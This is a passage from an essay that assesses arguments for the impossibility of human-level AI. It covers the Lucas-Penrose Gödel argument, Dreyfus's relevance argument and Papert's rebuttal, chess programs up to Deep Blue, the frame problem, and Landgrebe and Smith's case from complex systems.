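The argument still has defenders. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, a 2025 essay that argues against the possibility of artificial general intelligence, restates it for P-sentences. This version assumes that the ideal mathematician never endorses a false P-sentence, that he can recognize that the program proposed as a model of him is sound, and that the model is one fixed program rather than a series of ever stronger ones. The essay grants that a mechanist can avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting these assumptions.

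These assumptions have some basis. People who trust Peano arithmetic go on to accept its Gödel statement, although Peano arithmetic can't prove it. They can do the same with stronger systems, and no single system that they recognize as sound proves every statement they can accept this way. Lucas and Penrose are right about this, but they mistakenly extend it from systems we recognize as sound to all systems, including any that we might be.

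### What would follow if the argument were sound

If the argument were sound, the ideal human mathematician would not be a program. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas's argument, if correct, refutes the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as people. That follows if "the same" means exactly the same, but a machine might still do what people do, including mathematics, about as well as they do it.

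Lucas expected machines to outdo human minds in many respects, and allowed that one might be better in nearly all. He thought we could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but not a single machine to simulate every piece, just as there is a number greater than any given number but no number greater than all of them. He called the question the machine cannot answer "a rather niggling, even trivial, question", but it was enough for his purpose, which was to show that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better.

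Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, argues that no program fully models human intelligence. He reasons directly from Turing machines, without Gödel's theorem, and relies on what he considers a much weaker assumption about human soundness. He adds that his result does not contradict Turing's expectation that a machine could pass as human with a given interrogator for a limited time.

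A machine would seem to lose little in practice by being unable to prove its own Gödel statement. For a network of a trillion numbers, a version of G that wrote out the whole network would take over 30,000 years to read at one number a second. Nearly all published theorems follow from the standard axioms of set theory, and a program could in principle reach them by listing every proof from those axioms in order of length. This would be absurdly slow, but the difficulty is in searching efficiently, and Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that people search in a way that programs can't.

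A program that finds theorems, sometimes makes mistakes and never certifies that its own methods are sound could therefore be as good a mathematician as any living person, even if Lucas and Penrose were right about the ideal mathematician. To rule out such a program, they would need the only-way premise, for which Penrose offers some support.

In *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, as Penrose reports it, that everything a person ever says or does is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose replied that a store of ready-made answers would be exponentially large, and that filling it correctly already takes understanding. Both points hold against a look-up table such as Block's, but neither applies to a compact program that works out its answers. Penrose's only reply that covers programs in general is his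 contention that a computer without genuine understanding "will (at least in most cases) eventually be found out" by sensitive enough questioning. This restates the only-way premise as a prediction, which may be true but doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

Penrose also considers whether actual mathematicians could be programs that fall short of an ideal no program can meet. He admits that this may seem "not unreasonable", but asks how programs could even approach such an ideal. The program that crosses out entries is an example of one that does. No program can decide every P-sentence correctly, but this program's list gets closer and closer to the truth about all of them.

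Penrose's most ambitious attempt is about robots. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue between a man called Albert Imperator and a robot slightly better at mathematics than any human. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, describes the dialogue as a summary of the surrounding 200 pages. The robot's makers may have trained it, bred it by simulated evolution and fed it random inputs, so nobody need understand the resulting program. But Penrose argues that the makers know the procedures that produced it, and that from these they could in principle work out a formal system for everything such robots will ever assert with complete certainty. The robot is told the procedures, reasons about the system as the mathematician reasoned about S, and reaches a contradiction. It concludes that God must have slipped a divine algorithm into it through the random inputs, and goes mad.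 Penrose concludes that nobody could build such a robot by these methods.

If this argument worked, it would rule out other methods as well as copies of the human one, since it assumes nothing about how the robot thinks. But the robot reaches a contradiction only because it marks some of its assertions as beyond doubt and trusts that all of them are true. Penrose anticipates that robots might make mistakes even in these assertions. He replies that only finitely many of them matter to the argument, so it would take a "conspiracy" to prevent any computational procedure from weeding out the errors. No conspiracy is needed, because some procedure will remove the false assertions from any finite set, even if it is just a list of which ones they are. The robot would also have to know that the procedure had caught every error, and it may have no way to find that out. A robot that has checked a proof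 three times, thinks it is probably right and is willing to be corrected does not reach the contradiction.

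## The argument from relevance and common sense

Lucas and Penrose looked for a human advantage over programs in the foundations of mathematics, while Hubert Dreyfus looked for one in things that nearly everyone can do, such as following a conversation or finding a friend's face in a crowd. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that people can do these things because they can pick out what matters in a situation without first considering everything that might matter. In his version of the four-line argument, F is this sense of relevance.

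In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. When Dreyfus was writing, with two years to go, neither looked close. He found that game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all had quick early successes and then run into unexpected difficulties. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt and then spent hundreds of years failing to turn lead into gold.

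### Noticing what matters

Simon and Allen Newell had asked people to think aloud while they solved problems. One chess player first said he noticed an undefended rook, then worked out what would happen if he pushed a pawn, if the bishop retreated, and so on. Dreyfus called the second stage "counting out", or going through the possibilities one at a time. He argued that the player must have found the rook in some other way. People consider fewer than a hundred positions when they analyse a move, which leaves little room for checking every piece and all its possible defenders. And if the player had been counting out unconsciously at enormous speed, it would be odd for him to switch to doing it slowly and consciously.

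Dreyfus's explanation was fringe consciousness, an idea he took from the psychologist William James. Things at the edge of our awareness affect how we see what we attend to, although we never examine them separately. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a mere façade because we are dimly aware of the rest of the house behind it. In the same way, he thought, cues from all over the board make one corner look promising or dangerous.

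Dreyfus also held that people can tell the essential features of a problem from the inessential ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote the Logic Theorist, had also written a program that planned its solutions to logic puzzles. Eight of its twelve rules for transforming expressions made large changes and counted as essential, and the program first solved a simplified puzzle using only those eight. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the rules themselves before they started programming. The program therefore didn't show how a machine could discover what matters in a problem, which he thought was the hard part.

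The remaining ability is tolerance of ambiguity. Dreyfus borrowed an example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a boy has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program could work this out only if it had a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as fanciful. Dreyfus added that people remove only as much ambiguity as they need to. "Stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a colleague at Los Alamos. It doesn't specify a distance in either case, but both listeners know roughly where to stand.

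### Four kinds of intelligent activity

Dreyfus did not think that all intelligent activity depends on these abilities. He divided it into four areas and gave a verdict on each. (He renumbered the areas in his later book, so it is safer to use their names.)

| Area | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | Learning nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Yes |
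| Simple formal: exact rules and manageable calculations | Noughts and crosses, draughts, routine proofs in logic | Yes |
| Complex formal: exact rules but too many possibilities to try | Chess, Go, harder proofs | Only to a small extent |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on a situation that nobody has spelled out | Everyday language, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | No |

His argument was against digital computers, and he accepted that the brain is a physical device that produces intelligent behaviour. He even accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. So his barrier premise concerns programs that people could actually write and run, and he didn't claim to have proved mathematically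 that no program of any size could emulate human intelligence.

### Why counting out was supposed to fail

Unlike many who have argued that computers can't think, Dreyfus asked whether a machine could get the same results by a method of its own. He conceded that nothing in his account of human thinking ruled this out. Perhaps fast and accurate computers could "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant techniques. He wrote that only experiments could settle how far this approach would go, though the recent slowdown suggested the limit was near. He then tried to show that there is a limit somewhere.

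For games such as chess, the obstacle is exponential growth. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each, so looking ahead one move by each side means considering 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. Every further half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the number by 35. The last column below gives the time a machine would need at 200 million positions a second, far faster than any machine available in 1965.

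| Half-moves ahead | Positions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | less than a hundredth of a second |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 5 months |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 535 years |

The number of ways a chess game can go grows with each move, reaching roughly 10^123 when each side makes 40 moves. A program therefore needs heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which moves to ignore. Dreyfus thought this led to a dilemma. If the rules discard enough moves to stop the growth, they will sometimes discard the winning one, such as a surprising queen sacrifice. If they keep every move that could be good, the growth continues. Newell had suggested that the machine should consider queen sacrifices occasionally, at random. Dreyfus replied that it should consider them when they are relevant, and no known heuristic could determine when that was.

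He thought everyday life was worse, because it doesn't come with a complete list of possibilities. Suppose a machine bets on horses. Given each horse's age, jockey and past results, it might do better than the average handicapper. But a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. If the machine examines every fact that could make a difference, it will never finish. If it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Choosing facts at random doesn't help, since the machine would still need a list of them to choose from.

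He saw a similar problem in every attempt to make up for the missing ability with more programming. A program that decides which facts are relevant to a problem needs some way to decide what is relevant to that decision. This seems to require another program, and so on without end unless a person steps in. The meaning of each word in a passage also depends on the meanings of the others, so a machine that must settle every meaning exactly would have to settle all the others before it could settle any one of them.

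Dreyfus supports the only-way premise by arguing that a machine without a sense of relevance has to make everything explicit and go through it, which takes too long or never ends. His argument depends on the assumption that the machine has no third option besides having a sense of relevance or going through everything explicitly.

### Papert's reply

The mathematician Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that Dreyfus had overlooked most of the options. In his long and furious rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he coined the phrase "the unthinkable fallacy" for the mistake of declaring a procedure impossible because you can't think how to carry it out.

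Papert answered the circle of word meanings with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each equation alone gives x only in terms of y, but adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus had also argued that "danger" in chess can't be defined precisely, because the definition would eventually have to mention danger. Papert pointed out that programmers use such definitions all the time. For example, the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger whole number n is n times the factorial of n − 1. The definition refers to itself, but to a smaller case each time, so the calculation stops.

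Papert was just as scornful of the idea that a computer must search its store of facts item by item. A telephone directory is in alphabetical order so that nobody has to read it all. To find one name among a million, you can open the book in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat about twenty times. This is a good reply to the claim that a large store of facts is useless because searching it takes too long. It helps less with the horse race, because no one has put the world's facts in order of their relevance to horse races. Papert himself said that almost nothing was known about how fast a computer could find the closest match to an item in a long list, which is nearer to the problem Dreyfus had in mind.

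The horse race example has another flaw. Dreyfus had shown that the machine would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but Papert observed that so would any other person who wasn't superhumanly quick and well informed. Most bettors, for instance, don't know about the goldenrod either. Papert called this the "superhuman human" fallacy. Dreyfus showed that machines can't be infallible and then drew a conclusion about ordinary human intelligence, even though a machine with human-level capability could also lose some bets.

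Papert also cited programs that already did what Dreyfus said they couldn't. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the figure point by point would register the lines as equal. According to Papert, some real programs erred in the same direction as people, because a program has to use a line's surroundings to locate the line.

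None of this produced a program with common sense. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech, pictures or text, and that he couldn't show a machine that recognized family resemblances as people do. His point was about the burden of proof. He distinguished things that no finite machine can do from things that nobody yet knows how to make one do, and from things that would take too much money or too many talented people. Dreyfus had inferred that some things were impossible for any finite machine from failures that might have had one of the other causes, or might have been due to bugs. Papert was almost certain that the early chess programs were full of bugs.

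### What happened in chess

Chess provided a test because it was clear what counted as playing it well. In 1965 Dreyfus reported that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and described how a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game arranged by Papert. A computing newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as the only comment.

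Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but he made predictions elsewhere. He had written that the attempt to play complex games with rules of thumb borrowed from human players was "doomed to failure". *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) said that Mac Hack had apparently reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. He did not say that a machine champion was impossible. In principle a machine could calculate the whole game, and he called it an empirical question how far heuristics could go.

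In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It had 480 chips designed for chess and could examine up to about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, examining every possible sequence of twelve half-moves would take 535 years, as the table shows. But Deep Blue typically searched about twelve half-moves ahead in the few minutes it had for a move, and much further in forcing sequences such as exchanges of pieces.

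Much of the saving came from alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the machine has already found a move that leads to an even position, and is now checking a different move. If it finds one reply that would make it lose its queen, it can stop checking that move, because the opponent's other replies can't make it better than the first. The machine skips a huge number of positions and still chooses the same move as if it had checked them all. When it happens to check the best moves first, it needs to examine only about twice 35^6 positions, or 3.7 billion, to look twelve half-moves ahead, which takes 18 seconds.

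Deep Blue also contained a good deal of human knowledge. Its designers worked with grandmasters on its openings and on the thousands of features, such as the safety of the king, that it used to score positions. But it counted out possible moves, with no fringe consciousness, and did not zero in on an interesting part of the board the way Dreyfus said human players do.

So his dilemma was half right. Alpha-beta pruning discards no good moves, but the search still grows exponentially. He underestimated how far a machine could get before that growth stopped it. Deep Blue only had to search far enough ahead to beat a person, who doesn't see to the end of the game either.

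The match came forty years after Simon predicted that a computer would win within ten. In the late 1960s Papert was still calling that prediction a reasonable statement of what researchers considered possible in the near future. Dreyfus had correctly predicted that a person who zeroed in on the interesting areas and let a computer count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent, though this attracted less attention. In 1998 Kasparov began playing matches in which both players used computers, and for some years partnerships between people and computers were very strong.

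After Deep Blue's victory, Dreyfus answered that chess is a closed formal domain. The rules settle in advance everything that could be relevant, so calculation can succeed there without showing much about ordinary life. Dreyfus had drawn the same contrast between chess and betting on horses in 1965, so he didn't invent it to explain the defeat. But he had also put chess among the activities that computers could manage only to a small extent, because in practice it seemed to need the human ability to zero in. Computers later mastered Go, which he had placed in the same area. In that area, at least, the only-way premise is false, because a machine can beat people at chess without the sense of relevance that they may need to play it well.

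Stuart Armstrong, who has studied the record of predictions about AI, rated Dreyfus's predictions highly for an outsider. Dreyfus, he said, had foreseen that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that ambiguity and context would cause lasting trouble, and had seen how differently people and programs worked. But Armstrong thought Dreyfus took his claims too far, above all when he said that the limit of what computers could do might be near and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines with digital computers. Armstrong's counterexamples were chess, passable machine translation, and a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. Dreyfus's correct predictions were mostly about the methods of the 1960s and how long progress would take. The argument against human-level programs depends on the predictions that failed, which were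 about the limits computers could not pass.

### Contexts and the frame problem

By 1972 Dreyfus had a more general argument about everyday situations. A knife means different things in a kitchen, an operating theatre and a fight, so a machine needs the context to interpret it. But the machine can recognize the context only from features of the scene, and which features matter depends on a wider context. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. It would end if some signals meant the same thing in every context. His example was the female stickleback's red spot, which always means mating time to the male. He doubted that human life contains any such signals.

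A programmer could stop the regress by writing down the contexts and the rules for choosing between them. Dreyfus argued that to match human flexibility, she would have to make explicit everything she takes for granted in being human, with no way to tell when she had finished. Turing had suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. Dreyfus said this was beyond the psychology and computers of his own day, and he suspected that learning needs the same abilities as adult intelligence. He concluded that people organize their world through their bodies and needs, and that there is "no reason to suppose" that such a world is accessible "by any other means". This conclusion is very nearly the only-way premise, and Papert's objection applies to it too.

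AI researchers had meanwhile run into a related difficulty, the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a problem in logic. Suppose a robot knows the colour and position of a block, and has a rule that painting the block changes its colour. The robot can't deduce from this that the block is still in the same place after being painted. Someone has to add that painting doesn't change position, that moving doesn't change colour, and so on. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts about the world, this could take nearly 100,000 extra statements about what each action leaves unchanged.

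Logicians have largely solved this version. Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 that one rule for each changeable fact is enough. Under this rule, a fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action didn't make it false. That reduces 100,000 statements to about 1,000, provided someone has listed every way each fact can change.

Philosophers use the term "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a thinker knows what to take into account without checking everything. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour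 of the walls. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room identifying thousands of things to ignore until its bomb goes off as well.

The story is a good argument against programs that check everything, or that check whether each thing is worth checking. It would be an argument against all programs only if every program had to do one or the other. A program can also ignore the colour of the walls as people do, by never considering it. The difficulty is making sure that the program does consider the bomb. People sometimes fail at this too, as when they drive off with a cup of coffee on the roof of the car, but they are far better at it than the programs of 1984 were.

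### The alternatives Dreyfus rejected later

In the following decades, some researchers accepted Dreyfus's criticisms and tried to build machines that didn't work from lists of facts. Several drew on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who inspired much of Dreyfus's view and who held that we usually deal with things by using them, not by thinking about their properties. Dreyfus assessed their work in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007) and argued that each attempt left something out.

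Rodney Brooks built robots that responded directly to their surroundings and kept no internal map. Dreyfus approved, but objected that they reacted only to fixed features of the environment and couldn't discover that something new had become important. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game about a penguin and classified objects by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me". But the programmers had chosen all the roles. The philosopher Michael Wheeler proposed that a machine could use simple representations tailored to its current task. Dreyfus thought this raised the old question of how the machine would select the right ones.

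Dreyfus was more hopeful about the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied how rabbits recognize smells. On Freeman's account, each new experience reshapes the activity of the whole system, so what the rabbit has learned shows up directly in how it responds, and it doesn't have to look up the smell in a store of smells. Dreyfus saw this as a way for a physical brain to avoid the frame problem. But he argued that for a machine to respond to what is significant to human beings, it would also need something like our bodies, needs, pleasures, pains and cultural upbringing, and he saw little hope of programming all that. He and his brother Stuart had made much the same argument about neural networks in 1988, saying that a network must share people's needs and emotions and have a similar body if it is to generalize as they do.

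Dreyfus may well have been right about each of these systems, but he ends by demanding a human-like machine. A machine with human-level capability has to find out what matters to people, but things needn't matter to it in the same way. A vet can learn what matters to a cow without wanting to eat grass herself. Dreyfus could answer that a vet is also an animal and can start from her own needs. Those needs may be what allows her to learn about cows, but he gave no argument that nothing else could.

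### Larson on guessing at explanations

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, put the problem of relevance in terms of logic in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He started from three kinds of inference distinguished by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. If you know that rain makes streets wet and that it has rained, you can deduce that the street is wet. If you have seen many streets get wet in the rain, you can infer by induction that rain makes streets wet. And if you see a wet street, you may guess that it has rained, which Peirce called abduction. The guess could be wrong, since a burst water main or a cleaning truck might have wet the street. To guess sensibly, you have to know which of countless possible explanations are worth considering.

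Larson argues that ordinary understanding consists largely of such guesses. In his view, older AI systems relied on deduction, machine learning relies on induction, and no combination of the two amounts to abduction. He excludes other routes on the grounds that these are the three types of inference, none reduces to the others, and programs have only the first two. The myth in his title is that human-level AI is inevitable. He objects that nobody has any idea how to program abduction, but he doesn't claim to have proved that a machine could never do it.

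One objection is that people have been programming abduction since the 1980s. Given a list of diseases and the symptoms each can cause, a diagnostic program can look for the smallest or most probable set of diseases that explains a patient's symptoms. Larson regards such programs as really doing deduction, because people have already supplied the explanations to choose from. He has a point, since thinking of the explanation is often harder than comparing it with others.

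A more serious objection is that he classifies programs by how people make them. Training a network is a form of induction, but that doesn't mean the trained network can only do induction. Natural selection keeps whatever happens to reproduce, which isn't reasoning, yet it produced animals that explain things. Similarly, each step a computer takes follows from its instructions as strictly as any deduction, but the result can be a guess. We can find out whether a language model can come up with good explanations by asking it for some.

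### Organisms and what they can use

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, uses the problem of relevance to argue that algorithms cannot, even in principle, have general intelligence. They start with affordances, a psychologist's term for the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to a creature with a goal. A screwdriver can turn screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch a message on a wall. They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because the uses depend on what else is around and what someone wants, and no rule leads from the known uses to the next one. They say general intelligence requires finding new uses, which only organisms can do, because an algorithm can work only with possibilities that its makers have defined beforehand.

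If this argument is correct, no program can emulate human intelligence, even one that learns or controls a robot. A robot may learn from experience, but on this view its makers have still fixed what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as success.

The weak step is from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". An algorithm can find answers without a list of them, as column addition does with sums. In one sense, a program can also easily list the uses, because it can generate every string of up to a thousand characters, and those include any use that someone can describe in that length. As with Block's table, the hard part is picking out the sensible entries. So the argument depends on a different claim, that no program can pick out good ideas well enough, and the impossibility of a list doesn't establish it.

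In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Jaeger and four colleagues defend something closer to that claim. They distinguish small worlds, such as chess, where the problem is already well defined, from the large world, where organisms live and must first work out what their problem is. They argue that an algorithm needs a small world, whereas organisms can make one out of the large world because they constantly have to build and maintain themselves, which makes some things good or bad for them. They say that even a bacterium swimming towards sugar does this, and that no formal description can capture the process completely.

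The bacterium is a risky example, because biologists have written computer models that reproduce quite accurately how *E. coli* swims towards food by changing direction more often when the concentration isn't rising. Jaeger and his colleagues can reply that the biologists had to tell the model which chemicals matter, whereas the bacterium's ancestors had to find out. But the ancestors found out through evolution, over billions of years, and an individual bacterium inherits the answer much as a program does.

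People are more flexible than bacteria, and perhaps no program can completely capture how they decide what is relevant, but human-level capability requires much less than that. It also doesn't require that anything be good or bad for the machine itself. When a person asks for help fixing a leaking roof, the request makes the ladder, the weather and the price of tiles relevant, and the machine then has to notice problems such as the ladder being too short.

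## The argument from complex systems

Jaeger and his colleagues think that an algorithm can't deal with an open world as organisms do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach much the same conclusion from physics and mathematics. They hold that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that the processes that make people intelligent are too irregular for any model to capture. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument of the 2022 edition, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and in their version of the four-line argument, F is a kind of physical organization, which they call a complex system.

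### The premises

Rapaport pieced the argument together from the opening pages of the book. Slightly simplified, it goes:

1. The only way to engineer a machine with human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system.
2. To emulate a system in software, you need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
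4. No mathematical model predicts the behaviour of a complex system well enough for this.
5. So nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

Line 1 is the only-way premise, and lines 2 to 4 make up the barrier premise. By AGI, Landgrebe and Smith mean AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. The last part of this definition amounts to human-level capability, so a machine that coped that well would refute them even if it worked nothing like a brain.

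The words "well enough" in line 4 stand for two technical terms from the book, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2023). A model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build or emulate a system or one of its components. It is adequate for a set of requirements if what they build with it meets all of those requirements. An adequate model may contain errors, provided they don't matter for the purpose. For example, a tide table ignores the waves, but a skipper can rely on it to tell whether the boat will clear a sandbank by a metre. For AGI, the requirement is to cope about as well as people do.

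Landgrebe and Smith had argued for similar conclusions before the book. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they claimed that AGI requires the ability to emulate dialogue, but that there can be no mathematical models of how people behave in dialogue, and so no programs that implement such models. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they used a much less demanding definition of intelligence, from Rodney Brooks, who built robots without internal maps. On this definition, an agent has to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to stay alive and reproduce. They concluded that nobody can engineer the intelligence of a bee, let alone that of a person.

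### The seven marks of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems. They say that a system with any one of them is complex, and that human intelligence has all seven. Most of the examples in the table come from their *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, and the playground example comes from their 2021 paper.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
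| Change and evolution | New kinds of element and new ways of interacting can appear at any time | A language, whenever someone coins a word |
| Element-dependent interactions | The parts interact in ways that depend on what they are, so behaviour is irregular and unrepeatable | The stock market |
| Force overlay | Several forces act at once and may affect one another | A party guest on a diet who is offered a chocolate éclair |
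| Non-ergodic phase space | Long-run averages don't reveal what the system will do | Children in a school playground |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | A plant living on sunlight |
| Context-dependence | The surroundings change how the system behaves | A person in different company |
| Chaos | Differences too small to measure grow into large ones | A brain |

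According to Simon, force overlay in the book means that gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces all act in the system. A craving for an éclair isn't a force in this physicist's sense, so that example is only an analogy.

The phase space of a system is the set of all the states it could be in. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, so its phase space is a surface with angle along one side and speed along the other. A system is ergodic if, over a long enough time, it spends time in each region of this space in proportion to the region's size. A molecule of gas in a sealed container, for example, spends about half its time in the left half. Its average position over a long time is the same as the average position of all the molecules at one moment. In a non-ergodic system, the two averages can differ.

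In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) illustrate this with a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether your money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of these factors is 1.05, so the average fortune across a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, then after 100 rounds the typical player has 52 pence, while the average in a large enough crowd is over £13,000 because a few players have won enormous amounts.

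A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. One example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, discard the whole-number part and repeat. If two starting numbers differ by a millionth, they differ by two millionths after one step and four millionths after two. After about twenty steps the gap is as wide as the whole range, and the two sequences are no longer related. To predict twenty steps further ahead, you would have to measure the starting number a million times more precisely. Landgrebe and Smith say that predicting a brain would require measurements far finer than any instrument can make.

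But neither chaos nor non-ergodicity stops anyone from writing a program. The gamble and the doubling rule each take a line or two of code. Chaos only prevents us from predicting a particular system that we can't measure exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system, which they think has no such regular rule to write down. In their terms, its phase space varies, meaning that the variables needed to describe it change. When a child learns to swim, for example, describing the child takes new variables, and an equation with a fixed list of variables can't include ones that nobody has thought of.

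Whether the list of variables has to change depends on the level of description. A physicist who could track every particle in the child and the swimming pool would need no new variables when the child began to swim. Landgrebe and Smith can correctly reply that nobody could do this calculation. Language is a harder case for their argument, because people type new English words with the same 26 letters, and a program that reads and writes letters doesn't need a list of every future word.

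### Logic systems

They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict from logic and the laws of physics. Their examples include a toaster, a car radio and the solar system. A logic system has a fixed phase space, is ergodic in its main functions and depends little on its surroundings. The planets, for example, would orbit the sun in the same way if the solar system moved a few light weeks towards the nearest star. On this view all machines are logic systems, at least in the functions they were built for. Every neural network is also a logic system because it runs on a computer as an algorithm, so even a complicated network with billions of numbers in it is not complex in their sense.

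Three or more bodies that attract one another can move chaotically, and astronomers' calculations indicate that the planets do so over tens of millions of years. If one mark of complexity is enough, the solar system is complex. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that we can approximate it well as a logic system. In that case, their example is a complex system with an adequate model. Simon points out that NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home, but can't forecast the weather a month ahead. He is willing to grant that some systems have no adequate model. But we can't conclude that a system is one of them just because it is complex. That depends on the system and on what the model is for.

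### Why only emulation is supposed to work

Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI can be built only by emulating human intelligence, and they promise to reject strategies for building it any other way. One such strategy is to write programs that outperform people by using different methods. They accept that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plays Go better than people do, but they deny that it is more intelligent, because it can't solve new kinds of problem. They follow the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an organism behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately to a new situation, suddenly and without trial and error.

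Another strategy is to let intelligence evolve inside a computer. They answer that nobody can set up such a process, because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works. As for devices that nobody has invented yet, they say that these would be logic systems too, and so couldn't run the processes of a complex system. (They do allow one way of creating intelligence without mathematics, which is to have children.)

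Their answer about future devices applies to every machine, and their case for the only-way premise rests on it. But it shows at most that a machine can't be a complex system. They still have to show that a logic system can't cope with the world as well as a person does. Their reason is that people can build something to meet a set of requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave. Even if that is true, the model has to describe the thing they are building, not the creature whose work it will do. Tractors replaced horses on farms although nobody had a mathematical model of a horse, because the designers only had to understand tractors. The developers of a neural network likewise have an exact mathematical description of the network and don't need one of a brain. They can't calculate in advance whether the network's answers will be any good, so they test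 it.

### Whether new mathematics could help

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith mistake an epistemic "cannot" for a logical one in line 4, since they argue only that no known mathematics will do, not that no possible mathematics will. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that adequate models of complex systems would take discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and that leading figures, among them the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled this out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He also points out that they recognize only three types of logic that a computer can handle. They omit several others, including one that AI researchers at his and Smith's university have used for some forty years, which suggests that they may also have overlooked possible kinds of model.

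They answered that the limit is permanent because it probably lies in human biology. Our mathematical abilities, they said, only allow us to describe regularities, and complex systems behave irregularly. This is a claim about human psychology rather than a mathematical proof, and it is doubtful. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radium will be left in a hundred years. The doubling rule also shows that a very simple formula can produce irregular behaviour.

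A limit on the mathematics that people can devise may not limit the models that training produces. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call these models "implicit" mathematics because an optimization procedure sets billions of numbers that no mathematician chose. They also deny that such procedures can model complex systems, but they need a separate argument about the data to support this.

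Rapaport also argues against Landgrebe and Smith by quoting a textbook on complex systems that they cite. In it, Thurner, Klimek and Hanel reject the view that such systems are incomprehensible and write that they "are algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith replied that "algorithmic" here refers to algorithms that run in nature, not in computers, and that we can't work out the laws behind them. They may be right about what the word means, but Thurner and his colleagues still disagree with them about how well we can understand complex systems.

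### Whether an imperfect model would do

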